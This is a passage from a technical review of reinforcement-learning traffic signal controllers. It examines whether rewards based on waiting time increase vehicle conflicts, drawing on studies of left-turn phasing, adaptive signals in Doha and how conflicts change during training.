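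| 100% | 114 (4) | 200 (30) | 309 (56) |

In light traffic, permitted turns produced 16 percent more conflicts than protected ones. At capacity they produced 171 percent more, and crossing conflicts, which tend to lead to more serious crashes than rear-end conflicts do, rose from 4 to 56. The published percentages fall instead, from 332 percent in light traffic to 73 percent at capacity, but they don't match the counts printed beside them. The combined arrangement was about as safe as full protection in light traffic, when the protected green could serve most of the turning cars, but much less safe at capacity.

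Crash records are consistent with this. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) compares signal records with reported crashes in North Carolina, Utah and Georgia. At the Georgia sites, left-turning and oncoming vehicles collided more often, relative to traffic, where the oncoming stream left room for fewer turns. This compares different sites, so other differences between them may contribute.

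The phases that designers give a learned controller determine whether it can create this risk. Karbasi and colleagues gave left turns their own greens. Mundane and colleagues used only two phases, north–south and east–west, so their left-turning vehicles share a green with oncoming traffic whatever the controller chooses. If a controller can choose between protected and permitted turns, a waiting-time reward will favour permitted turns whenever they move more cars.

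### Phases in an unexpected order

Drivers who use a signal every day learn its order. Some start to roll when the movement that usually goes before theirs gets a red light, and pedestrians may step off the kerb at the same moment. An acyclic controller has no fixed order, so it can give the next green to a different movement, whose traffic may then conflict with those who started early.

Engineers often keep signal phases in a fixed order because they worry that a new order would confuse drivers who are used to the old one, but the Federal Highway Administration found little research to support this. A flexible order could even improve safety by releasing a left-turn queue before it blocks the lane beside it, or by stopping a queue from reaching the previous intersection. Simulations can't show whether a new order would confuse drivers if the simulated drivers respond only to the light and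 the vehicles around them, because they never learn to expect a particular order.

Changing the order of green lights can still affect simulated conflicts by changing how traffic arrives. On the road with three intersections, the researchers first gave left turns in both directions a green light before through traffic. They then moved the left turn in one direction after through traffic, expecting fewer conflicts, but the count rose from 430 to 504 with the 50-second cycle and from 340 to 368 with the 105-second cycle. Earlier federal simulations of a single intersection had found no appreciable difference between early and late left turns, so the effect probably depends on how groups of cars travel from one signal to the next.

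Changing the order of signal phases can create a hazard at intersections with permitted left turns. A northbound driver waiting in the middle of the intersection to turn left may see the northbound light turn yellow, assume that oncoming traffic also has a yellow, and complete the turn. If the controller has kept the southbound light green, the oncoming cars won't stop. Traffic engineers call this the yellow trap. It can't happen if the green lights for both directions always end together, or if left turns are always protected.

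### Faster traffic and more of it

A controller that reduces waiting lets more cars pass without stopping, so more of them enter the intersection at full speed. If one of them collides with a driver running a red light, the crash is more severe. A car at 13.9 m/s has about four times the kinetic energy of one at 7 m/s. Time to collision (TTC) doesn't measure this severity, because a small gap closing slowly can give the same value as a large gap closing fast.

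The evidence for this effect is thin. *Queue-Responsive Adaptive Signal Control vs. Webster Optimization* (2026) compares a fixed-time plan in SUMO with a hand-written rule that gives longer greens to approaches with more queuing and waiting. The rule raised the average speed by 47.9 percent, from 1.07 to 1.59 m/s, yet conflicts fell by 11.2 percent. Even the higher speed is only about walking pace, so most of the gain must have come from cars standing still for less time. The result is therefore weak evidence about cars crossing at 50 km/h.

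Conflicts also increase with traffic. With the cycle fixed at 65 seconds, the Federal Highway Administration counted 31 conflicts an hour at 30 percent of capacity and 170 at full capacity. That is 5.5 times as many conflicts with 3.3 times as much traffic, so conflicts per vehicle rose too. But a better signal adds little traffic by itself. In the SUMO comparison, the queue-based rule served only 2.6 percent more vehicles than the fixed-time plan. Traffic would rise substantially only if shorter waits attracted drivers from other roads, which an experiment with a fixed number of arrivals can't test.

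### Fewer stops and shorter queues

Shorter waits can also prevent conflicts by reducing how often drivers brake. A driver who arrives at the back of a standing queue has to brake, and may have to stop twice if the green ends before the queue clears, while a driver who reaches a green light after the queue has cleared doesn't have to brake.

The queue-based rule shows how this might work. Each of the four approaches received 600 vehicles an hour and had its own green, so left-turning cars never faced oncoming traffic. Every two minutes, the rule changed each green by at most 5 seconds, never setting it below 15 seconds. Average delay fell from 119 to 102 seconds, the average queue from 7.5 to 6.9 vehicles per lane, and conflicts from 8,452 to 7,504. These conflict totals are far higher than the federal ones partly because the threshold was a TTC of 3 seconds. Some greens grew from 20 seconds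 to as long as 60, so fewer phase changes, as well as shorter queues, may have contributed to the drop in conflicts.

The same comparison included a fixed-time plan based on Webster's formula, a standard way to choose a cycle length that minimises delay. This plan lengthened each green from 20 to 22 seconds. Delay fell by 4.8 percent, but conflicts rose by 7.7 percent, whereas the federal studies would predict fewer conflicts with longer greens. *Queue-Responsive Adaptive Signal Control vs. Webster Optimization* attributes the rise to longer clearance intervals, but these were the same length in all three plans. Each plan had only one simulation run, so chance may explain some of the rise, and some of the fall in conflicts under the queue-based rule.

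Real crashes provide better evidence that smooth arrivals help. The National Academies measured how well signals were coordinated with the platoon ratio, which is the share of vehicles arriving on green divided by the share of time the light is green. If the light is green 40 percent of the time and 48 percent of vehicles arrive during it, the ratio is 1.2. With $R$ as the platoon ratio, the fitted model multiplies the expected number of fatal and injury crashes by

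$$e^{-2.07(R-1)}$$

A ratio of 1.2 is therefore associated with about 34 percent fewer of these crashes than a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 0.8 with about 51 percent more. The estimate is based on 98 crashes at 23 intersection approaches. Given its standard error, the reduction at a ratio of 1.2 could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 55 percent.

In the same model, split failures, which are greens that end before the waiting vehicles have cleared, are also associated with more crashes, but the link is weaker and isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The hourly numbers of split failures and of vehicles entering on yellow rose and fell together so closely that the researchers couldn't put both in one model. Crash records like these therefore can't separate the risk from vehicles entering on yellow from the risk from queues that don't clear.

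A learned controller can get more vehicles to arrive on green while also changing phases more often. Poudel and colleagues trained one that did both. It coordinated its signals into a "green wave" that let vehicles pass several signals without stopping.

### Which conditions favour fewer conflicts

In light traffic there are few queues to clear, and most cars that meet a yellow light are travelling at full speed. Frequent signal changes are therefore likely to add conflicts, as they did in the federal simulations at 30 percent of capacity, unless the controller can find a gap and change the signal when no car is close to the stop line. This should be easiest in light traffic, provided that the controller's input includes speeds or its reward favours waiting for a gap.

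Near capacity, shortening queues matters more, and moving green time to the approach that needs it can prevent a lot of braking. Taking green time from a busy approach increases braking. When the Federal Highway Administration kept the cycle at 65 seconds and cut the main street's green by the largest amount it tested, main-street conflicts rose from 80 to 101 an hour. Adding the same amount reduced them only to 77. In the invented example, the main road could spare its green because only two cars were coming. If a dense platoon had been coming, stopping it would have caused more waiting and more braking, and the reward would have favoured holding the green.

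Permitted left turns are also most dangerous in heavy traffic, so the phase set matters most when shorter queues would most increase the controller's reward. Protected turns avoid these crossing conflicts, but they add phases, which means more yellow time and longer waits. In earlier federal simulations of diamond interchanges, where a road meets the ramps of a motorway, the safer number of phases also depended on traffic. Three phases led to fewer conflicts than four at low volumes but more at high volumes.

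The minimum green limits how often the controller can interrupt traffic. The queue-based test used four phases in a fixed order, with 15-second minimum greens and 6 seconds between greens, so each green could end at most 43 times an hour. Karbasi and colleagues' controller can alternate between two phases of 10 seconds with 4 seconds of yellow, ending each green up to 129 times an hour. Mundane and colleagues used two phases with 5-second minimum greens and 2-second yellows, which would allow about 257. The federal simulations covered 43 to 95 cycles an hour, so their figure of just over two conflicts per cycle may not hold for the learned controllers that switch most often.

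## Conflicts and collisions under controllers trained only for efficiency

Two studies compared controllers trained only for efficiency with fixed-time signals and reached opposite results. Du and colleagues counted 3.5 times as many collisions under the learned controller, while Karbasi and colleagues counted 71 percent fewer conflicts. They measured different events at different kinds of intersection, so both results can be right. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues comes closer to changing only the reward.

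### More collisions with permitted left turns

Du and colleagues simulated two intersections in SUMO: an invented one with four approaches and twelve movements, and a model of Bachemer Strasse in Cologne with eight approach lanes, which used real traffic data. Both had permitted left turns and U-turns, and simulated drivers sometimes ignored vehicles already in the intersection.

At the invented intersection, the learned controller had an average delay of 10.66 (presumably seconds), 61 percent lower than the fixed-time plan's 27.38. But it had 24.5 collisions per run, 3.5 times the fixed-time plan's 7.0.

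It isn't clear which controller produced these figures, because Du and colleagues head the table IPPO but label the row 3DQN, which is a different learning algorithm. Their 3DQN controller learned from waiting time, and their IPPO controller learned from queue length and the longest wait in each lane. Neither reward includes collisions, so the controller was trained only for efficiency in either case, but the result can't be attributed to one reward.

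Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The figures are averages over ten runs, so the totals were 245 and 70 collisions. If collisions follow a Poisson distribution, as real crashes roughly do, chance would typically move these totals by about 16 and 8. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because if all ten runs used the same trained network, training it again could have given a different result.

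The table doesn't give the number of vehicles, so collisions per vehicle can't be calculated. The two rates would be equal only if the learned controller had served 3.5 times as many vehicles as the fixed-time signal. That is implausible, because an average delay of 27 seconds suggests that the fixed-time signal wasn't overloaded and that most vehicles got through in both cases.

The ranking was the same at the Cologne intersection, where Du and colleagues tested a cyclic and an acyclic controller. Both had more collisions than the fixed-time plan. In general, letting a controller choose phases in any order increased collisions.

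Most of the collisions probably involved left turns. One remedy that Du and colleagues tested does nothing except turn the signal red for a permitted left turn when their safety rules classify the turn as dangerous. It reduced collisions by 94 percent at the invented intersection and by 86 percent in Cologne. A rule about left turns would be unlikely to prevent so many collisions if most didn't involve left turns, although it may also have changed how the controller timed the other greens.

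The fixed-time plan also included permitted left turns, so these turns alone can't explain why the learned controller did worse. The controller may have saved time by shortening the protected left-turn greens, which would have forced more drivers to turn through gaps in oncoming traffic. Comparing the lengths of the protected greens under the two systems would test this.

### Fewer conflicts with protected left turns

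The controller that Karbasi and colleagues trained on waiting time gave left turns their own green phases. They compared it with SUMO's default fixed-time plan, which has a 90-second cycle, using 1,200 vehicles on random routes over 1.5 hours. They repeated the comparison with automated vehicles replacing some or all of the human drivers. The table gives the conflicts they counted and the rate per vehicle, calculated from their totals.

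| Automated vehicles | Signal | Rear-end | Crossing | Total | Conflicts per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fixed-time | 2,582 | 253 | 2,835 | 2.36 |
| 0% | Learned | 592 | 225 | 817 | 0.68 |
| 20% | Fixed-time | 2,109 | 178 | 2,287 | 1.91 |
| 20% | Learned | 477 | 152 | 629 | 0.52 |
| 40% | Fixed-time | 1,629 | 137 | 1,766 | 1.47 |
| 40% | Learned | 380 | 113 | 493 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Fixed-time | 98 | 0 | 98 | 0.08 |
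| 100% | Learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

With human drivers only, rear-end conflicts fell by 77 percent (Karbasi and colleagues report 80) and crossing conflicts fell by 11 percent, from 253 to 225. The smaller fall could be due to chance. If these counts vary like crash counts, two signals with the same underlying risk would often differ by 20 or more crossing conflicts.

Protected turns may explain why crossing conflicts hardly changed. Because no car turns across oncoming traffic, most crossing conflicts should come from phase changes, when the last cars of one phase are still in the intersection as the next phase starts. The controller can choose when to change phase, but it can't lengthen the 4-second yellow. Karbasi and colleagues suggest more generally that the signal has little effect on vehicles already passing through the intersection.

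The learned controller's advantage over the fixed-time signal was nearly constant in the mixed fleets, with about 72 percent fewer conflicts at both 20 and 40 percent automated vehicles. Karbasi and colleagues counted 629 conflicts under the learned signal with 20 percent automated vehicles, close to the roughly 650 under the fixed-time signal with 80 percent. The fixed-time signal with a fully automated fleet had 98, so the counts don't support their conclusion that it would be about as safe as the learned signal with 20 percent automated vehicles.

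The rates are also surprisingly high for such light traffic. The 1,200 vehicles arrive at 800 an hour on 16 approach lanes, or one car per lane every 72 seconds. If cars arrive at random and spread evenly over the lanes, only about four in ten follow another car in the same lane during the same 90-second cycle. Even if each of these cars had a conflict, and SUMO recorded it once for each vehicle involved, there would be fewer than 0.9 rear-end conflicts per vehicle, compared with 2.15 under the fixed-time signal.

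Some encounters may therefore have been counted several times, or the traffic may have been more bunched than described. Repeated records would inflate the count most where cars stop and start in queues, which happens more under the fixed-time signal. The learned controller probably reduced rear-end conflicts, but the reduction may be smaller than the reported 77 percent.

### Different rewards at the same intersection

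Both comparisons set a controller that responds to traffic against a signal that doesn't, so neither shows how much of the difference comes from the reward. Al Rafi and colleagues instead compared controllers with different rewards. Most of these trained in CityFlow, a simulator that can't compute conflicts, before the test in SUMO on a hidden objective. The version weighted toward safety was

$$R_{\text{hidden}} = -\left(0.5\,\phi_{\text{queue}} + 2\,\phi_{\text{conflict}}\right)$$

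where each $\phi$ is a cost divided by a fixed number to put it on a common scale. A vehicle adds to the conflict cost if its TTC to the vehicle ahead drops below 1.5 seconds at any point in the simulated hour. Each vehicle counts only once, and crossing conflicts don't count at all.

The benchmark has ten road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China. The mismatch lowered scores on all ten networks, whether the hidden objective favoured safety, emissions, fairness or efficiency.

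Al Rafi and colleagues tried three ways to adjust the training reward, each using only the total score from test hours in SUMO, without data on the conflicts behind it. Across the benchmark, only one method did better than no adjustment. It estimates the hidden weights from the scores and keeps the original controller as a fallback. In the safety tests with PressLight, a controller that learns from pressure, this method fell back on the original on at least six of the ten networks. The training reward had no conflict term, so changing its weights could reduce conflicts only indirectly.

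The next table shows results for PressLight at single intersections in Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States. The first five controllers had no conflict term in their training or selection. Three of these are the adjusted versions from the test in which the hidden objective favoured fairness, meaning that a similar number of cars should get through from each approach with waiting vehicles. Al Rafi and colleagues trained the last two controllers directly in SUMO.

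| Reward | Tempe: travel time (s) | Tempe: queue | Tempe: conflicts | Bullhead: travel time (s) | Bullhead: queue | Bullhead: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 159.4 | 11.3 | 259 | 129.1 | 4.7 | 160 |
| Adjusted, weights estimated from scores | 165.1 | 14.2 | 668 | 145.6 | 10.8 | 736 |
| Adjusted, best of a fixed set of weights | 156.6 | 10.0 | 342 | 128.5 | 4.4 | 202 |
| Adjusted, automated search for weights | 155.0 | 8.8 | 404 | 147.0 | 11.6 | 625 |
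| Queues, waiting and fairness | 162.2 | 12.4 | 840 | 122.9 | 2.1 | 210 |
| Queues and conflicts | 155.4 | 9.4 | 173 | 122.3 | 2.0 | 64 |

The two controllers trained in SUMO give the clearest evidence that the reward affects conflicts. In Bullhead City, their travel times and queues were almost identical, and they served 1,374 and 1,376 vehicles. But the controller whose reward left out conflicts had 210 conflicts, more than three times as many as the 64 under the controller trained to avoid them. In Tempe, the difference was nearly fivefold, at 840 and 173. Travel times in both cities were also slightly shorter under the controller trained to avoid conflicts.

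This still doesn't show the effect of a reward based only on waiting. The fairness term had four times the weight of the queue term and twice that of the waiting term, and equalising traffic between approaches may itself increase braking. Comparing against the pressure controller avoids the fairness term and gives smaller reductions, 33 percent in Tempe and 60 percent in Bullhead City. But that controller was trained in CityFlow, so the simulator differs as well as the reward. Al Rafi and colleagues also used a single random seed, so another training run might give different gaps between the controllers.

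Efficiency alone did not determine safety among the five controllers trained only for efficiency. In Tempe, their average travel times were within about 10 seconds of each other, but their conflicts ranged from 259 to 840. The fastest of the five had more conflicts than the pressure controller. In Bullhead City, the two controllers with the longest queues had by far the most conflicts, as one would expect if many conflicts happen when drivers brake behind standing cars.

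In Tempe, the controller trained to avoid conflicts had fewer conflicts than the other controller (173 versus 840) but more emergency stops (23 versus 6), so it would look more dangerous if judged by emergency stops. Many of the 840 conflicts may have been controlled stops behind other cars.

On some other networks, controllers trained on conflicts scored well partly because they served fewer cars. At an intersection in Hangzhou, China, the number served in an hour fell from 1,954 under the pressure controller to 1,022 under the controller trained on conflicts, and average travel time rose from 120.5 to 398.4 seconds. At an intersection in Cologne, the number served fell from 1,995 to 1,001. Cars in a stationary queue have no conflicts with each other because none is closing on the one ahead.

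Al Rafi and colleagues had found a similar flaw in an early version of their fairness objective. Gridlock scored well because traffic on every approach was held up equally, so they added a penalty for waiting. The safety objective penalizes queues, at a quarter of the weight it gives conflicts, but does not penalize waiting. As a result, it rewards a signal for keeping cars from moving, so it is misspecified too.

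### Adaptive signals on real roads

Cities have long used signals that adapt to traffic without reinforcement learning. One widely used system, SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), uses detector readings to adjust the cycle length, the division of green time and the timing between neighbouring signals. Engineers write its rules and choose its phases, so its safety record is only indirect evidence about learned controllers. But that record covers real drivers, who make mistakes that SUMO's simulated drivers don't.

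In *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026) note that some evaluations of SCATS and similar systems have reported fewer total and injury crashes. They cite three, including one by Fink, Kwigizile and Oh (2016) in Oakland County, Michigan. They add that most evaluations treat the adaptive rules as a black box, so it is hard to tell which signal changes helped.

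Their own study tested a change to SCATS in Doha, where the system runs more than 450 intersections. Crash and violation records, signal logs and video indicated that at night and in other quiet periods, red-light entries and conflicts were disproportionately common in the phase that gives green to straight traffic from opposite directions at the same time. Opposing straight streams don't cross, so the conflicts presumably involved turning vehicles or drivers running red lights.

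Nader Nezhad and Mohammed changed the signals to give each direction its own green when traffic was light. They also added about 3 to 4 seconds of all-red time on critical approaches and, at some junctions, separated heavy straight traffic from turning traffic. Of the 133 junctions they assessed, 98 were suitable for the change only in quiet periods, typically from 23:00 to 05:00 on weekdays. Another 19 were suitable for permanently dropping one or more risky phases, and 16 were unsuitable.

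During the hours the change was active, conflicts per 10,000 vehicles fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Severe conflicts, with a time to collision or post-encroachment time below 1 second, fell by more than 25 percent. Red-light entries per 1,000 cycles fell by about 18 percent, while comparison junctions stayed broadly the same. Average delay rose by 3 to 5 percent, and rear-end conflicts did not increase.

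If these figures are right, a small increase in delay led to a much larger fall in conflicts. A controller trained only on waiting time would not be rewarded for adding that delay, and would run both straight streams together at night whenever this moved cars sooner.

The Doha study can't show whether SCATS is safer than a fixed-time plan, because SCATS ran the signals both before and after the change. It also can't separate the effect of the new phases from that of the longer all-red time. The study used past crashes and violations to find risky patterns, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean. The comparison junctions rule this out only if their earlier records were similarly bad.

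### Why the results differ

In Karbasi and colleagues' fixed-time simulation, 91 percent of the conflicts were rear-end. Du and colleagues counted collisions that happened because drivers ignored vehicles already in the intersection, and these mostly involve crossing paths. These simulated drivers still keep a safe distance from the car ahead, so less hard braking in queues would hardly affect Du and colleagues' collision count.

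The crossing conflicts in Karbasi and colleagues' study are therefore a better comparison for the collisions in Du and colleagues' study. Du and colleagues found 3.5 times as many collisions, while Karbasi and colleagues found 11 percent fewer crossing conflicts. These results still differ greatly, but much less than the headline figures do.

A single controller could produce both results. Suppose a fixed-time signal has 500 rear-end conflicts and 20 crossing conflicts in an hour, and a learned controller has 150 and 60. The total falls by 60 percent, from 520 to 210, while crossing conflicts triple. If crossing conflicts lead to much worse crashes, the new signal could be more dangerous despite the lower total.

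Making the simulated drivers more reckless raises the number of collisions under any signal. If each encounter has the same small chance of ending in a collision, doubling that chance roughly doubles the count under both signals and leaves the ratio between the counts unchanged. Reckless drivers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the factor of 3.5. The learned controller must also have created more encounters in which recklessness was dangerous, or encounters that were more likely to end in a collision.

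Karbasi and colleagues used SUMO's usual crash-free drivers, so their simulation measures how often cars come close when drivers behave safely, but not what happens when a driver fails to yield. A learned signal could do well in their test and badly in Du and colleagues' test with the same timing.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they handled left turns. Du and colleagues allowed drivers to turn left through oncoming traffic. These turns probably caused most of the collisions in their study, and a rule about left turns removed most of the resulting collisions. Karbasi and colleagues' controller could not give green to left turns and oncoming traffic at the same time, so it could shorten waits without creating such encounters.

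Karbasi and colleagues don't say whether SUMO's default plan also protected left turns at their intersection. If the plan had permitted left turns, the learned controller had a safer set of phases than the fixed-time plan. Some of the small fall in crossing conflicts would come from the phases the researchers chose for the controller, not from what it learned.

Karbasi and colleagues tested only one, very light traffic level, with one car per lane every 72 seconds. In such light traffic, a responsive controller can often give green to an approaching car without stopping anyone else. Near capacity, it would have to stop a stream of traffic whenever it changed phase, so the 71 percent reduction may not hold on busy roads. Karbasi and colleagues recommend testing both lighter and heavier traffic.

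Conflict rates also depend on the intersection. Under Al Rafi and colleagues' pressure controller, about 12 percent of vehicles had a rear-end conflict in Bullhead City, compared with 65 percent at the single intersection in Cologne, even though the type of controller, the reward and the threshold were the same. Someone comparing results from different intersections could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the controller.

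**The fixed-time plan.** A 90-second cycle is very long for the traffic that Karbasi and colleagues simulated. Webster's formula gives the delay-minimising cycle length as

$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

where $L$ is the time lost to phase changes in each cycle. To find $Y$, one divides the traffic in the busiest lane of each phase by the most that lane could carry with a continuous green, and adds up the results. Four phases with 4 seconds of yellow each give $L = 16$. If a third of the cars turn left and a lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, $Y$ is about 0.15 and the best cycle is about 34 seconds. Four of the learned controller's 10-second greens, with their yellows, would take 56 seconds.

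The default plan therefore made many drivers wait while few or no cars used the green. A learned controller could avoid many of these stops and the rear-end conflicts that come with them. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their controller with Webster's method.

A plan with shorter waits would not necessarily be safer. In the Federal Highway Administration's simulations, shorter cycles led to more conflicts, especially in light traffic. A vehicle-actuated signal would be a better baseline because, like the learned controller, it responds to traffic. If it prevented as many conflicts as the learned controller, most of the benefit would come from responding to traffic rather than from learning.

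Du and colleagues' fixed-time plan had more than twice the delay of the learned controller, so it too may have been poorly suited to the traffic. If it changed phase less often or gave left turns longer protected greens, those choices could have prevented collisions as well as lengthened waits. A better-timed fixed plan could have had more or fewer than 7 collisions.

### A comparison that would isolate the reward

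To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train one controller on waiting time alone and another on waiting time plus a conflict term. Both would need the same intersection, phases, yellow times, minimum greens, traffic, driver model, training algorithm and number of simulated hours. Al Rafi and colleagues' pair of controllers trained in SUMO comes closest to this, apart from the fairness term. A controller trained on their efficiency objective, which contains only queues, delay and waiting, would be a better match for the one trained on conflicts.

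The two controllers should also serve the same number of vehicles and have similar average waits. Otherwise, the conflict term could look effective just because it holds cars back, as it did in Hangzhou and Cologne. Researchers could adjust the term's weight until the waits match, then compare rear-end and crossing conflicts separately, per vehicle served. They would need to train each controller several times, because a single pair could differ by chance.

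Repeating the experiment with protected and permitted left turns would test the most likely explanation for the disagreement. If the waiting-time controller had more crossing conflicts than its counterpart only when permitted turns were available, a reward without a conflict term would be dangerous mainly when combined with risky phases. Engineers could then remove much of the danger by using protected turns, without changing the reward. If the gap remained with protected turns, the cause would be the timing of the phase changes.

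A city deciding whether to install a learned controller would instead need to compare it with a well-timed version of the city's existing signal. The controller could result in fewer conflicts than the existing signal but still more than if it were trained with a better reward.

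## How conflict counts change during training

Testing a finished controller gives one conflict count, which doesn't show whether conflicts were still falling or had begun to rise when training stopped. Researchers can find out by plotting conflicts and reward for each training episode, a complete simulated run that often covers an hour or so of traffic. If waiting keeps falling while conflicts rise, the controller is cutting the last few seconds of waiting in ways that make traffic less safe.

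This plot is easy to misread, because a controller makes many random choices early in training and few later on.

### Conflicts caused by random choices

A Q-learning controller picks a random phase with probability ε (epsilon). *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual schedule, in which ε starts high, falls over a set period and ends slightly above zero so that an occasional random choice can get the controller out of a mediocre plan. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2024), training lasts 300 episodes and ε falls fastest between episodes 90 and 210.

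The random choices a controller makes during training cause some stops and conflicts. Karbasi and colleagues trained a controller with four phases, 10-second greens and 4-second yellows. If such a controller chose entirely at random, it would pick a different phase three times out of four, or about 208 times an hour. If the trained controller changes phase at 30 percent of its decisions, it makes about 96 changes an hour. Each change can show a yellow to drivers who are already close to the junction, and a random change may stop a busy road for an empty one. Conflicts would therefore probably fall as random choices became rarer during training, even if the controller learned nothing that made its own choices safer.

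The end of exploration can even hide a controller that is getting worse. As a rough approximation, the number of conflicts in a training episode is

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,C_{\text{own}} + \varepsilon\,C_{\text{random}}$$

where $C_{\text{own}}$ is the number the controller's own choices would produce and $C_{\text{random}}$ the number that random choices would produce. (It is only approximate because a queue left by one random choice affects what happens after the next few decisions.)

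Suppose random choices would produce 600 conflicts an hour. Early in training, ε, the share of choices made at random, is 0.8 and the controller's own choices would produce 150, so the total is 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 600 = 510 conflicts an hour. Late in training, ε is 0.05 and the controller's own choices would produce 250, so the total is about 268. The recorded conflict rate falls by almost half, even though the rate from the controller's own choices rises by 67 percent.

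Researchers who train automated cars often measure safety during and after training separately. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 8.6 percent of training rounds ended in a collision when no safety supervisor restricted the car's choices. The researchers also tested the car's policy every 50 rounds and found that the car could still collide after full training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports almost no safety during training for an ordinary learned driver and attributes this to exploration. Exploration should be less dangerous in signal control, because a random phase change still includes a yellow light, whereas a random steering choice can send one car straight into another.

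### Telling exploration and misspecification apart

To remove the effect of exploration, researchers can freeze the controller at intervals and test it without random choices. A Q-learning controller then always picks the phase with the highest estimated value. Some other controllers, including the one Poudel and colleagues trained, have no ε and instead assign each option a probability and draw from those probabilities. Testing such a controller without exploration would mean always taking the most probable option, which is the right test only if the installed signal would also choose this way.

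A misspecified reward shows up as waiting times that keep falling from one frozen version of the controller to the next while conflicts level off or rise. A rise is stronger evidence than a plateau, which may occur simply because some drivers have to brake behind a queue under any signal.

Conflicts can rise during training simply because more cars are moving. An untrained network may pick the same phase repeatedly, so most cars stand still and have few conflicts with each other. As the controller learns to serve every approach, those cars start moving and have more conflicts. Counting the vehicles served would show whether this had happened.

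Another possible cause is the training traffic. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues started their controllers on light traffic, then moved them to near-saturated and over-saturated traffic. Conflicts per episode would probably rise under that schedule even with a fixed-time signal. Poudel and colleagues set demand in each episode at random between 1 and 2.25 times the observed level, which would make conflict counts fluctuate between episodes regardless of learning.

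The reward may be misspecified even if waiting and conflicts fall together, because conflicts could fall steadily throughout training and still end far above the level reached by a controller trained to avoid them.

### The published curves

Very few studies plot safety while a traffic-signal controller is being trained. No published study appears to plot rear-end and crossing conflicts by episode, with exploration turned off, for a controller whose reward is based only on waiting time.

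Du and colleagues come closest to showing how conflict counts change during training. They plot training curves for their unmodified controller and for versions with added safety rules, at an invented intersection and at one in Cologne, where they used both cyclic and acyclic control. At the invented intersection, the version with a safety penalty in its reward did best on waiting and collisions together and converged fastest. In both Cologne settings, a version that overrides dangerous left turns did best. It also converged fastest under acyclic control, but a version with a penalty in its learning error converged faster under cyclic control.

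The overriding version kept collisions low throughout training. This is expected because its rule blocks dangerous turns whether the controller chose them at random or based on what it had learned. The low collision count is therefore weak evidence that the controller itself learned to be safer.

Du and colleagues use the curves to compare how fast and how well the versions learn. They don't discuss whether the unmodified controller's collisions rose or fell as its waits got shorter, which is the comparison that would reveal misspecification. Collision counts are also noisy. At the unmodified controller's final average of 24.5 per run, chance alone would typically move a single episode's count by about 5.

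*Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment* (Essa, 2021) plots the conflict rate over about 450 episodes. The reward was the negative of the number of rear-end conflicts, which a statistical model predicted from the traffic in each lane. The plot therefore tracks what the controller was learning to reduce, and can't show what happens to conflicts when the reward is waiting time. It also wouldn't show any rise in crossing conflicts.

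Other studies plot only the reward or efficiency during training. Karbasi and colleagues report that the negative reward shrank from about 30,000 to 5,000 over 40 episodes and that delay fell substantially, but they give conflict counts only for the final comparison with the fixed-time signal. They stopped at 40 episodes because of hardware limits and suggest trying 50 or 100. Their results don't show whether more training would cut conflicts further or raise them.

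The delay curves show that delay can't stand in for conflicts. After 40 episodes, delay was about the same whatever the share of automated vehicles, but conflicts ranged from 817 with human drivers to none with a fully automated fleet. These runs varied the drivers and the conflict threshold, not the signal's reward.

Poudel and colleagues measure the signals' behaviour more directly, by counting how many of seven mid-block crossings show green to vehicles at the same time. The average rose from about 3.55 to 3.75 during training, which they take as evidence that the signals learned to coordinate. However, this average depends only on how much green each signal gives, not on whether the greens coincide. Seven signals that each chose at random between vehicles and pedestrians would average 3.5. The rise means that vehicles had green about 54 percent of the time instead of 51, which could happen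 without any coordination.

Poudel and colleagues also counted an average of 284 phase switches under the trained controller and 54 under fixed-time control over ten runs. With more than five times as many switches, drivers have to react to many more yellows. It is unknown whether this led to more conflicts, because they report conflicts only for crossings without signals, where the average rose from 1.8 at half the normal demand to 28.1 at two and a half times normal demand.

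In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization*, Afriyie and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for an intersection beside roadworks with a reward that includes the risk of conflicts between merging vehicles. They plotted only the combined reward during training and measured conflict risk afterwards, in 50 test episodes per controller. Higher speeds alone could raise the combined reward, so the plot doesn't show whether conflict risk fell during training.

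The exploration schedule is also unclear. It repeatedly multiplies ε, the probability of a random choice, by 0.995, from 1 down to a minimum of 0.01, over 500 one-hour episodes. If this happens once per episode, 8 percent of choices are still random at the end of training. If it happens at every one-second step, ε reaches its minimum about 15 minutes into the first episode. Most of the rise in reward comes in the first 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, or about three to six episodes if a training step is one second, which fits an update at every step better. Anyone interpreting a conflict curve from this controller would need to know which schedule was used.

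*Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) finds a trade-off between waiting and safety. As green times grew longer, serious collisions tended to rise, while the total time vehicles spent stopped fell until greens reached 30 to 40 seconds. But the paper plots collisions against green length rather than training episodes, so the plots don't show whether a controller would learn to exploit this trade-off.

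*A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested saved versions of a learned driver at intervals as it trained to join a highway. Collisions fell to a minimum at 350,000 episodes, then swung between high and low. The researchers used a script to pick the best saved version, since the last one could easily have been worse. If signal controllers behave similarly, a single test at the end of training could land on a good version or a bad one.

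### Testing saved versions

A sound way to measure the change is to save a copy of the controller, called a checkpoint, every 20 or 50 episodes. Researchers then run every checkpoint on the same set of simulated traffic, with learning and random choices turned off. They should also run the existing signal on that traffic as a baseline.

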